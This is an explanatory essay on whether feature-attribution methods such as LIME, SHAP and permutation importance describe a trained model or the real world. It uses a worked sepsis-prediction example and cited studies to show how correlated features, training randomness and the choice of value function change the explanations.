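# Do post-hoc explanations describe the model or the world?

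## What is a post-hoc explanation an explanation of?

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model behaves, and is produced by a separate method after training. People want these explanations because the most accurate models are often too complex to follow. A hospital risk score, for example, may come from a thousand decision trees, and no doctor can work through that arithmetic at the bedside. The most common kind of explanation lists the model's inputs, each with a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Readers usually care less about the model than about the patient, the customer or the disease, so they tend to take the numbers as information about those. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether that is justified.

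Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common test case. Hospitals watch for it with software such as the Epic Sepsis Model, from the American health-records company Epic. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the model's second version computes a new score from 66 features every 15 minutes and issues an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by the health system. Suppose the alert comes with an explanation that lists low blood pressure first. A doctor can take this to mean that the low reading raised the score, or that low blood pressure is making the patient worse and treating it would help. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research hub on causality in healthcare AI, uses a similar example and warns that a clinician may mistake a feature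 the model used for the cause of a disease process.

The wording of real products makes that mistake easy. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a one-time test that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in April 2024, has a result screen that sorts a patient's measurements by their contribution to the score. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the agency's summary, reproduces a sample screen for a patient at very high risk. The screen lists a respiratory rate of 63 breaths a minute, a systolic blood pressure of 77 mm Hg and five other values under the heading "Parameters Increasing Risk of Sepsis". According to the more careful accompanying text, a positive score indicates that the feature increased the *estimated probability* of sepsis, which is the model's output rather than the patient's actual risk.

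Clinicians can learn to read such scores. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 30 clinicians the interface of a sepsis diagnostic with and without the scores. The clinicians interpreted the scores correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the version that included them. But the study measured only whether clinicians could interpret the scores and whether they felt they understood the algorithm better, so it provides little evidence of what they would then conclude about a patient's blood pressure.

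### Models, features and attributions

Both the alarm and the test are products of supervised learning. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) defines a supervised model as a function from features to a target. The features are the input variables, such as age, pulse and blood pressure, and the target is the quantity to predict, such as whether the patient develops sepsis. A learning algorithm fits the function to past cases for which both were recorded, usually by reducing a loss, which measures the gap between predicted and actual targets. This procedure favours features that lower the loss, whether or not they cause the target. Wright and colleagues therefore tell epidemiologists that methods built for prediction do not, by themselves, help to understand diseases or identify risk factors.

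Some models, such as a decision tree with four leaves, need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. For the rest there are many post-hoc methods, and most of this literature concerns feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction or to the model's accuracy. An attribution can be local, covering one prediction for one patient, or global, covering the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) also distinguishes feature effects, which describe how the prediction changes as a feature's value changes, from feature importance, which describes how much the feature matters for the model's performance. A feature can have a steep effect and still have low importance if it hardly varies from one patient to the next.

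### How the main methods work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining individual predictions. LIME makes many altered copies of a single input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. The linear model is meant to behave like the complex one near the original input, a property Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere.

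Permutation importance is older and global. The statistician Leo Breiman proposed it in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees, and *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) generalises it to any prediction model under the name "model reliance". One shuffles the values of a single feature among the patients, so that each patient gets somebody else's blood pressure, and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the notation of Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, with $\ell$ for the loss and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for patient $i$'s data after the shuffling of feature $j$, the importance is

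$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right].$$

A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in the same year, shows how a feature affects the model's predictions rather than how important the feature is. To make the plot, one sets the feature to the same value $x$ for every patient, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values of $x$ gives a curve.

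SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. Imagine revealing a patient's features to the model one at a time and noting how far the prediction moves at each step. The size of a feature's step depends on what came before it, so one averages over every possible order, and the average is the feature's Shapley value:

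$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set of features already revealed. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. The value function $v(S)$ defines what the model is taken to output when one knows only the features in $S$.

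Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 10% with no information about the patient, 30% given blood pressure alone, 20% given pulse alone and 50% given both. Blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Pulse adds 10 or 20, so its value is 15. The two values sum to 40, the difference between the starting estimate and the final one. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy it and two other conditions: absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

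The model has no output for "blood pressure alone", although those numbers depend on one. It was trained on two inputs and needs both, so somebody has to decide what to put in place of the missing pulse. Lundberg and Lee defined the value function $v$ as the average prediction given the known features, then approximated it by treating the features as independent. Researchers have argued since about which of the two is the right definition. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure.

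All four methods alter or withhold the model's inputs and measure the effect on its outputs. Shuffling the blood pressure column, for example, changes the model's input data but not any patient's blood pressure. LIME, partial dependence plots and SHAP, as described here, do not need the recorded outcomes. Given the same model and inputs, they would return the same scores even if every patient in the file had recovered. Permutation importance does use the outcomes, but only to measure how much accuracy one particular model loses. Any information these scores give about sepsis therefore comes through the model.

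### The process, the data and the model

An explanation is therefore the last link in a chain of four. The first is the data-generating process, the real causal mechanism by which infections, circulatory failure and treatments produce the values in the hospital's records. The second is the dataset, a finite sample of what that process produced. The third is the model, a function fitted to the sample.

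*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the later part of the chain as a pipeline from data to model to explanation, with a question at each link. The first is whether the model correctly characterises the data, and the second is whether the explainer correctly explains the model. Success at the second link is usually called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Either link can fail without the other, since an explanation can accurately describe a poor model's errors or misdescribe what an excellent model has learned.

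Even if an explanation describes the model accurately and the model fits the data well, the explanation reaches only as far as the data. Records show which values occur together, but quite different processes can produce the same pattern. For example, low blood pressure will accompany bad outcomes if it causes them or if a third condition causes both.

Researchers often overlook these gaps. Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, typically that a feature had a positive or negative impact on the outcome. Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper already claims in its introduction that correctly interpreting a model's output "supports understanding of the process being modeled", although its theorems concern only the model's output.

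A high score for low blood pressure could thus support any of three claims. The claim about computation is that the model's output depends on the blood pressure value. The claim about association is that blood pressure and the outcome are correlated in the population the data came from. The claim about causes is that changing a patient's blood pressure would change the outcome. The first claim does not guarantee the second, because a model overfitted to a small sample can rely on a coincidence that does not hold for new patients, and the second does not guarantee the third.

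In one of the original demonstrations of LIME, an explanation was true as a claim about the model's computation and about associations in the data, but false as a claim about causes. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. The word was associated with atheism in that collection: it appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. But adding "Posting" to a message does not make the message about atheism. The explanation was still useful to readers who wanted to know about the model, because it showed that the classifier had learned a quirk of the archive and would fail elsewhere.

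CHAI describes a medical counterpart, in which a model correctly labelled a scan as showing brain cancer but the explanation tool highlighted the patient's eyeball. No radiologist would conclude that the eyeball caused the tumour, but with sepsis that safeguard is missing because the causal story is believable. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a literature review in which 64 studies reported some form of explanation, notes that the highlighted predictors were often clinically plausible. It also warns that importance does not establish causality, since a variable such as the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure may only reflect how ill the patient already was. The plausibility of a predictor is therefore a poor test of whether its score supports a claim about the world or only about the model.

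### Causes in a small example

Stating the causal claim exactly takes some notation, which comes mostly from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, saying how that variable is produced from its direct causes and from random influences outside the model. An arrow in the accompanying graph runs from each cause to its effect. Consider a model with four variables: circulatory failure $L$, which nobody measures directly; pulse $P$; the drop in blood pressure $B$, where a higher value means a lower pressure; and the outcome $Y$, a measure of how badly the patient is doing some hours later. Its graph has three arrows, all from the same source:

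$$L \to P, \qquad L \to B, \qquad L \to Y.$$

Let $L$, $P$ and $B$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, so that a value of 2 means two standard deviations above average. The equations are

$$P = \sqrt{0.9}\,L + U_P, \qquad B = \sqrt{0.9}\,L + U_B, \qquad Y = 2L + U_Y.$$

$L$ and the $U$ terms are independent, normally distributed noise. $U_Y$ has variance 1, and $U_P$ and $U_B$ have variance 0.1, so $P$ and $B$ correlate at 0.9. Neither appears in the equation for $Y$, so neither causes $Y$.

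This assumption simplifies physiology. In real patients, very low blood pressure starves the organs of oxygen and so causes harm itself. The example removes that causal arrow so that the right answer to the causal question is known in advance.

The do-operator distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that value. Conditioning on $B = 1$ selects the patients whose drop in blood pressure is one standard deviation above average. They tend to have failing circulations, and their expected outcome is $E[Y \mid B = 1] \approx 1.9$. The expression $do(B = 1)$ means setting the blood pressure from outside, for example with a drug. In the model, this replaces the equation for $B$ with $B = 1$ and leaves the other equations alone. Since $Y$ does not depend on $B$, the expected outcome is $E[Y \mid do(B = 1)] = 0$, the same as the average over all patients. Intervening on circulatory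 failure does change the expected outcome, to $E[Y \mid do(L = 1)] = 2$.

Now suppose a learning algorithm receives the pulse, blood pressure and outcome of a great many patients, but not $L$. It might learn the model $f(P, B) = P + B$, which matches the best possible prediction from these two features to within a fraction of a percent. For a patient with $P = 2$ and $B = 2$, the model predicts 4, while the average prediction is 0. Because the two features play identical roles, any value function that treats them alike gives each a Shapley value of 2.

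So low blood pressure accounts for half of this patient's predicted decline. That is true as a claim about the model's computation, and also as a claim about association, since $B$ and $Y$ correlate at about 0.85. As a claim about causes it is false by construction, because $B$ has no effect on $Y$ in this example. Changing the model's input from $B = 2$ to $B = 0$ lowers the prediction from 4 to 2, but giving the patient a drug that brings $B$ to 0 would leave $Y$ unchanged, since $Y$ depends on $L$. Sarpong and Commey note that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about the data-generating process. Here the assumption would have to be that $B$ affects $Y$, and nothing in the model or its Shapley values shows that this is false.

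## If two features carry the same information, which one does the model use?

The model $P + B$ gives pulse and blood pressure equal weight, but the same patient records could have produced a very different model. A learning algorithm might have put all the weight on the pulse, giving $2P$, or all of it on blood pressure, giving $2B$. For a model with weights $a$ and $b$, the equations of the sepsis example give a mean squared error of

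$$E\big[(Y - aP - bB)^2\big] = \big(2 - \sqrt{0.9}\,(a+b)\big)^2 + 1 + 0.1\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

The first term depends only on the total weight, which is 2 in all three models. The 1 is noise in the outcome that no model can predict. The last term comes from noise in the two measurements, and it shrinks when a model splits its weight, because independent errors partly cancel. The table shows the results, along with the Shapley values for the patient with $P = 2$ and $B = 2$ under SHAP's independence approximation.

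| Model | Mean squared error | Score for pulse | Score for blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2P$ | 1.41 | 4 | 0 |
| $2B$ | 1.41 | 0 | 4 |
| $P + B$ | 1.21 | 2 | 2 |

Always predicting the average would give an error of 5, the variance of the outcome. The three models reduce this error by 72%, 72% and 76%, and all of them predict 4 for this patient. The patient's physiology is the same in every case, but one explanation attributes the whole predicted decline to pulse, another attributes it to blood pressure, and the third divides it equally between the two.

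Since $P + B$ has the lowest error, a linear regression with enough data would learn weights very close to $(1, 1)$. With 100 patients, the fitted weights still vary considerably from sample to sample. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.11, while their difference has one of about 0.49, so it takes much more data to estimate how the weight is split between the two features than to estimate the total.

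### How learning algorithms divide the weight

The loss for a linear model often includes a penalty on large weights, to discourage overfitting. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for $2P$ and for $2B$ but only 2 for $P + B$, so it favours splitting the weight between the two features. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2 for all three models, so small differences in fit determine which one it selects.

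Those differences can arise by chance. Suppose that in one sample the pulse has a covariance of 2.00 with the outcome, blood pressure has one of 1.98, and the two features are correlated at 0.99 instead of 0.9. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the lasso gives the pulse a weight of 1.90 and blood pressure a weight of exactly 0. Ridge regression at the same strength gives 1.04 and 0.86. The elastic net, which combines the two penalties, gives 1.12 and 0.78 when each has half that strength. (The strength multiplies the sum of absolute weights for the lasso, or half the sum of squared weights for ridge, and the result is added to half the mean squared error.) If the next sample reversed the two covariances, the lasso would drop the pulse instead.

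The lasso tends to keep only one of several correlated features when they are near duplicates or the penalty is heavy. With the same covariances and a correlation of 0.9, it keeps both features, with weights of 1.09 and 0.89, because each reading still adds enough information to justify its penalty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by independent researchers, overstates this tendency by claiming that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, however weak the correlation.

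In tree ensembles, the division depends on the order of the trees' splits. Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Suppose the first tree splits on the pulse, perhaps because its random subsample of patients slightly favoured it. Blood pressure then has less left to explain, since the model already contains most of what the two share. Caraker and colleagues derive from a simplified version of this process that the trees should split on the first feature $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as often as on its partner, where $\rho$ is the correlation. This ratio is 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9. In their simulations at the same correlation with XGBoost, a popular boosting library, it ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on tree depth, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

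A random forest trains each tree separately on a resample of the data. It usually also limits each split to a random subset of the features, so when pulse is unavailable, the tree uses blood pressure instead. Over many trees, the forest uses the two features about equally.

Neural networks start from random weights and adjust them in small steps that reduce the loss. The simplest network, a single linear unit with inputs $P$ and $B$, shows why the starting point matters. If the weights start at 0.5 for $P$ and −0.5 for $B$, they reach 1.39 and 0.57 after 20 steps of gradient descent on half the mean squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1. Swapping the starting weights swaps the final weights. The sum of the weights has almost reached its best value, but the difference between them has shrunk only from 1 to 0.82, because the loss curves 19 times more sharply along the sum than along the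 difference. The error is within 3% of the minimum, so an engineer has little reason to continue training. A large network has many more directions in which the loss barely changes, and along these the trained weights still depend on the random start.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

Leo Breiman named this multiplicity the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Deep learning researchers later treated it as a reliability problem. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then compared them on stress tests,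 which examine behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. Models with the same accuracy on ordinary test data performed differently on the stress tests in every area studied, including medical imaging and prediction from health records.

That divergence distinguishes underspecification from the more familiar failure in which the training data make a misleading feature useful. In that case, every model trained on the data should learn to rely on that feature. Underspecified models rely on different features, and the usual accuracy figures don't show which ones a hospital's model uses.

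The sepsis models would fail such a test in this way. On the original patients, $2P$ and $2B$ were equally accurate. If every patient on a ward took a drug that held the pulse at its average value, $P = 0$, and changed nothing else, the error of $2B$ would stay at 1.41, while that of $P + B$ would rise to 2.21. The error of $2P$ would rise to 5, no better than always predicting the average.

### Reporting a range instead of a number

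If many models are equally defensible, one can report how much any of them might depend on a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed this in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They start with a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear models, and a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ that predicts well. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class whose expected loss $L$ exceeds the reference model's by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

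$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : E[L(f)] \le E[L(f_{\text{ref}})] + \epsilon\}.$$

For each model they compute its model reliance on a feature, which is permutation importance expressed as a ratio:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss after scrambling the feature}}{\text{expected loss with the data intact}}.$$

A reliance value of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the model's loss unchanged, and a value of 2 means that scrambling it doubles the loss. The range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set is called model class reliance. If even the highest value is near 1, no good model in the class relies much on the feature, and if the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on it substantially.

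In the sepsis example, model reliance on the pulse is about 6.4 for $2P$, 2.6 for $P + B$ and 1 for $2B$. The range across good models depends on how much error above the best possible is tolerated. The errors of $2P$ and $2B$ are about 17% above the best possible, so a tolerance of 10% excludes both. It admits weights from roughly $(1.78, 0.22)$ to $(0.22, 1.78)$, which give a reliance on the pulse between about 1.1 and 5.5. A tolerance of 17% widens this range to between 1 and 6.4. Reporting either range is more honest than reporting only the best model's 2.6, though no rule fixes how much extra error is acceptable.

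Fisher and his co-authors mainly applied their method to COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot inspect its formula, so they fitted flexible models to the records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict the COMPAS violent-recidivism score rather than actual reoffending. They allowed a tolerance of 10% of the loss. Reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, which means that some good models did without these variables, and scrambling them raised the loss of any good model by at most 56%. For age, number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. They concluded that race and sex play at most a modest part in the score. This conclusion requires at least one model in the set to rely on these variables to the same degree as COMPAS does,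 which nobody outside the company could check.

Scrambling a feature also gives a different result from removing it and retraining. Scrambling the pulse multiplies the error of $2P$ by 6.4, but a new model fitted to blood pressure alone has an error of 1.40, marginally lower than that of $2P$. So $2P$ relies on the pulse, even though the outcome can be predicted almost as well without it. Some diagnostic methods use this difference by deleting the top-ranked feature, retraining, and checking whether a correlated feature takes its place. Salih (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Multicollinearity*, reviewed methods that adapt explanations to correlated features and found only seven papers that met his criteria.

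### How much explanations change in practice

Contradictions in real datasets are sometimes less stark than those between $2P$ and $2B$. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack among 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. The models had comparable accuracy, and their SHAP rankings largely agreed on the most important of the ten features but differed considerably on the others. Body mass index, for example, ranked last in the decision tree and the logistic regression but higher in the boosted-tree model.

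Even retraining the same type of model can change how features are ranked. Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a breast-cancer dataset, the order of two correlated features differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models, close to the 50% expected if the order were random.

They also prove that no ranking can avoid the problem without declaring a tie. Suppose one good model relies more on the pulse and another relies more on blood pressure. A fixed ranking that puts either feature first misdescribes one of the models. How much this matters in practice depends on how often good models disagree, so the survey is more important than the theorem. As a remedy, they average the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% in their tests. Features that are equally important across the models then tie.

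Decision trees allow a more systematic check because algorithms can list many near-optimal trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the feature ranking from the single best tree with a ranking based on at least 10,000 good trees, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, where the best tree was a fair guide to the larger set, but −0.22 on a bank dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the correlations to 0.89 and 0.64, which suggests that a modest sample of good models often captures much of what a huge one would show.

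Correlated features also replace one another in sparse models, which are limited to a few inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 features and a correlation setting of 0.9, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) collected 1,000 near-optimal models limited to ten features each. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600, and the two had similar importance scores. An analyst who saw only one model would have had no evidence that the other feature would do almost as well.

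Some coarser summaries change less when a model is retrained. Explanations of image classifiers are often maps that highlight influential pixels, and these can change with the random seed. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scores whole regions of the image and correlates the scores between models. For two standard network designs, the main correlations were highly stable across seeds. Retraining can therefore undermine a claim about one pixel or feature while leaving a claim about a broader region or group intact. Similarly, in the sepsis example, the total weight on pulse and blood pressure is much more stable than the way it is split between them.

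### Is the variety harmless if only one model is in use?

The equally good alternatives in the Rashomon set are irrelevant to an audit of the one model a hospital runs, because that model's weights are definite. If the hospital uses $2P$, a faulty pulse monitor will corrupt its alarms, but a faulty blood pressure cuff will not. An explanation that attributes the output entirely to pulse is therefore correct. Replacing it with an average over other models would hide the fact that the alarms depend only on pulse, which the engineers need to know.

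Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. The main reason given for refusing a loan could be either one, depending on the random seed. They regard such an explanation as a coin flip, but it can still accurately describe the model that made the decision. It no longer applies once the lender retrains the model, and it gives the applicant no grounds for thinking that low income, rather than high debt, makes people default.

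The objection fails for that kind of conclusion. The weights of $2P$ are definite, but they depend partly on the random seed used in training, and the physiology of sepsis does not. A researcher who read $2P$ as evidence that pulse matters and blood pressure does not would have concluded the opposite from $2B$, which is equally accurate on the same patients. This problem also arises in medical research with biomarkers, the measurements used to sort patients into groups. In *From hype to reality*, Fröhlich, Balling and colleagues (2018) point out that many different sets of biomarkers can separate the same patient groups about equally well, and they connect this to the models capturing correlations rather than causes.

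Agreement across all good models is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which one training returned. But it holds only for the features in the dataset. If the hospital had recorded blood pressure but not the pulse, every linear model within 10% of the best would have a reliance on blood pressure above 4.7. Blood pressure would look essential, although the pulse could replace it and neither affects the outcome.

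Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, try to account for features missing from the data. They used decision trees to predict whether each of 10,459 credit applicants would repay a line of credit. Every near-optimal tree relied on a risk score supplied by an outside agency. The best tree was 71% accurate, but some trees with 68% accuracy did not use the agency's score at all. Those trees might describe the true repayment patterns of groups that differ in an unrecorded feature, such as income. Donnelly and colleagues therefore widen the Rashomon set (the set of near-optimal trees) to include somewhat less accurate ones, and conclude that other features could easily replace the agency's score. How far to widen the set depends on how much the missing features matter, which the analyst has to assume.

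## Why do explanation methods score the same model differently?

A hospital that uses a single model can still get conflicting explanations of it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. The methods measure different things, so better approximations would not remove all of this conflict. Shapley value methods disagree mainly because they use different value functions, which determine the model's output when only some of the patient's features are known.

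### Two ways to fill in a missing reading

Suppose one knows a patient's pulse but not the blood pressure. The conditional value function averages the model's predictions over patients who have that pulse. With $S$ for the set of known features and $x_S$ for their values, it is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

The interventional value function, which some papers call marginal, holds the pulse fixed and averages over the blood pressures of all patients, whatever their own pulse:

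$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the unknown features. This version breaks the dependence between known and unknown features but keeps any dependence among the unknown ones.

Suppose the model $f = aP + bB$ scores a patient with $P = 1$ and $B = 1$, whose pulse is one standard deviation above average and whose blood pressure is one below. The average prediction is 0, so both value functions equal 0 when neither feature is known. They equal $a + b$ when both features are known, and differ only when just one is known.

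In the interventional version, an unknown reading contributes its average, which is 0. Knowing only the pulse gives $a$, and knowing only the blood pressure gives $b$. The pulse therefore adds $a$ whether it comes first or second, and the scores are $(a, b)$.

In the conditional version, a pulse of 1 also changes what one expects of the blood pressure. $P$ and $B$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, so the expected value of $B$ is $\rho$. Knowing only the pulse then gives $a + \rho b$, and knowing only the blood pressure gives $b + \rho a$. The pulse adds $a + \rho b$ if it comes first and $a - \rho a$ if it comes second. Averaging the two, and doing the same for blood pressure, gives

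$$\phi_P = a - \tfrac{\rho}{2}(a - b), \qquad \phi_B = b + \tfrac{\rho}{2}(a - b).$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, the model $2P$ has interventional scores of $(2, 0)$ and conditional scores of $(1.1, 0.9)$. For $P + B$, both methods give $(1, 1)$. The model $2P$ doesn't use blood pressure, but the conditional method gives blood pressure 45% of the credit because a patient with low blood pressure probably has a fast pulse.

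Subtracting one conditional score from the other gives

$$\phi_P - \phi_B = (1 - \rho)(a - b).$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two features' conditional scores is only a tenth of the difference between their weights. At 0.99, the scores are $(1.01, 0.99)$ for $2P$ and $(0.99, 1.01)$ for $2B$, so a small estimation error can hide which feature the model weights. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, saw the same splitting of credit in simulations with three features, and found that estimates of conditional scores converge more slowly as the correlation rises.

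The two methods differ most visibly for unusual patients. Suppose the blood pressure is low, $B = 1$, but the pulse is average, $P = 0$. The model $2P$ predicts 0, the same as for the average patient, and both interventional scores are 0. The conditional scores are −0.9 for pulse and +0.9 for blood pressure. Someone who learned the blood pressure first would expect the model to output 1.8, and learning the pulse would bring that expectation back to 0. Averaging over both orders halves these changes, giving +0.9 for blood pressure and −0.9 for pulse.

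Interventional scores also depend on the data, not only on the model. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) considers a heart-disease model that adds a cholesterol measure and a blood sugar measure with equal weight. In the example, cholesterol is spread evenly between −1 and 2, and blood sugar between 0 and 3. A patient with 0 on both gets −0.5 for cholesterol and −1.5 for blood sugar, because 0 is 0.5 below the average cholesterol and 1.5 below the average blood sugar. The same patient would get different scores in a hospital where those averages were different.

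LIME and Shapley values compare a prediction with different averages. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a driver will crash. Shapley values divide up the gap between a driver's predicted risk and the average for everyone with a licence, while LIME's scores concern the gap from the average for similar drivers. A cautious young man could get a positive Shapley value for his age but a LIME score near zero.

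### Shuffling a feature or refitting without it

Other methods measure lost accuracy over a whole dataset. Shuffling the pulse column adds about 7.6 to the mean squared error of $2P$ and about 2.0 to that of $P + B$. But a new linear model fitted to blood pressure alone has an error only 0.19 higher than that of $P + B$.

The increases of 2.0 and 0.19 both measure what happens to $P + B$ when the pulse becomes unavailable, but the first is about ten times larger. After shuffling, the model still adds a pulse value to every prediction, but it is another person's pulse. That noise accounts for 1.0 of the 2.0 increase. Another 0.8 arises because the model gives blood pressure a weight of 1, when the best weight for blood pressure alone is about 1.9. The remaining 0.19 comes from losing information that the pulse carries and blood pressure does not.

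| Score for the pulse | $2P$ | $P + B$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | 2 | 1 | How far this patient's pulse reading, as an input, moves the output |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.1 | 1 | How far learning this patient's pulse moves the output one expects |
| Shuffling | 7.6 | 2.0 | How much accuracy this model loses if its pulse readings are wrong |
| Dropping and refitting | −0.01 | 0.19 | How much accuracy a new model loses by doing without the pulse |

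An engineer who wants to know how badly a faulty pulse monitor would disrupt the alarms needs the third row. A manager deciding whether to buy pulse monitors needs the fourth row, which suggests that blood pressure cuffs would work nearly as well in this hospital.

For certain models that minimise prediction error, the conditional value function approximates the output of a model retrained on the known features alone, according to a result by Covert, Lundberg and Lee that Ter-Minassian and colleagues report. In the sepsis example, the expected output of $P + B$ for a patient with blood pressure $B$ is $1.9B$, and the best model fitted to blood pressure alone also predicts about $1.9B$. The match is looser for $2P$, whose expected output is $1.8B$, because $2P$ is not the best model of the two features.

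### Should an unused feature always score zero?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function and computed the interventional one as an approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the interventional function is the right one to use, and that researchers make the explanations worse when they adjust it to approximate the conditional one more closely.

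In one example, two binary features always take the same value, and the model returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. When both features are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above its average. The interventional method assigns all of this difference to the first feature. The conditional method assigns ¼ to each feature, even though the model ignores the second, so a positive conditional score does not show that the model uses a feature.

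Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turn this objection into a formal requirement, the dummy axiom. A feature $i$ is a dummy if changing it never changes the output, whatever the other features are:

$$f(x_i, x_{N \setminus i}) = f(x_i', x_{N \setminus i}) \quad \text{for all } x_i,\ x_i',\ x_{N \setminus i},$$

where $N$ is the set of all features. The axiom requires every dummy to score zero. Shapley's original theory contains a condition of almost the same name, but that condition concerns the value function $v$ instead of the model $f$. In the conditional version, learning the blood pressure does change $v$, even for the model $2P$. Conditional scores therefore satisfy Shapley's condition while violating the dummy axiom, and his uniqueness theorem cannot settle which value function to use.

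Sundararajan and Najmi found the violation in ordinary data. They fitted a lasso to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the resulting model used three of the ten features, but the conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven. They worry that such scores could mislead an auditor who has required a company to leave a certain feature out of its model. Even if the company complies, the auditor may see a large score for that feature and conclude that the model still uses it.

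Chen and colleagues argue that the same behaviour can be useful. A lender can remove a sensitive feature such as race from a model and still depend on it through correlated features, and a conditional score for the removed feature would reveal this. They add that a simple correlation analysis could also find such proxies.

In other cases the conditional method makes an unfair model look better. Ter-Minassian and colleagues imagine a model that recommends treatment based only on sex, in a population where men are more often eligible for surgery. Eligibility gets a positive conditional score, which suggests that the model uses a legitimate medical criterion. The interventional score for eligibility is correctly zero. But a zero interventional score for sex would not prove that a model is fair. If a model recommends treatment only for patients who are both male and eligible, and the dataset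 contains only men, sex scores zero because there are no women in the data for comparison.

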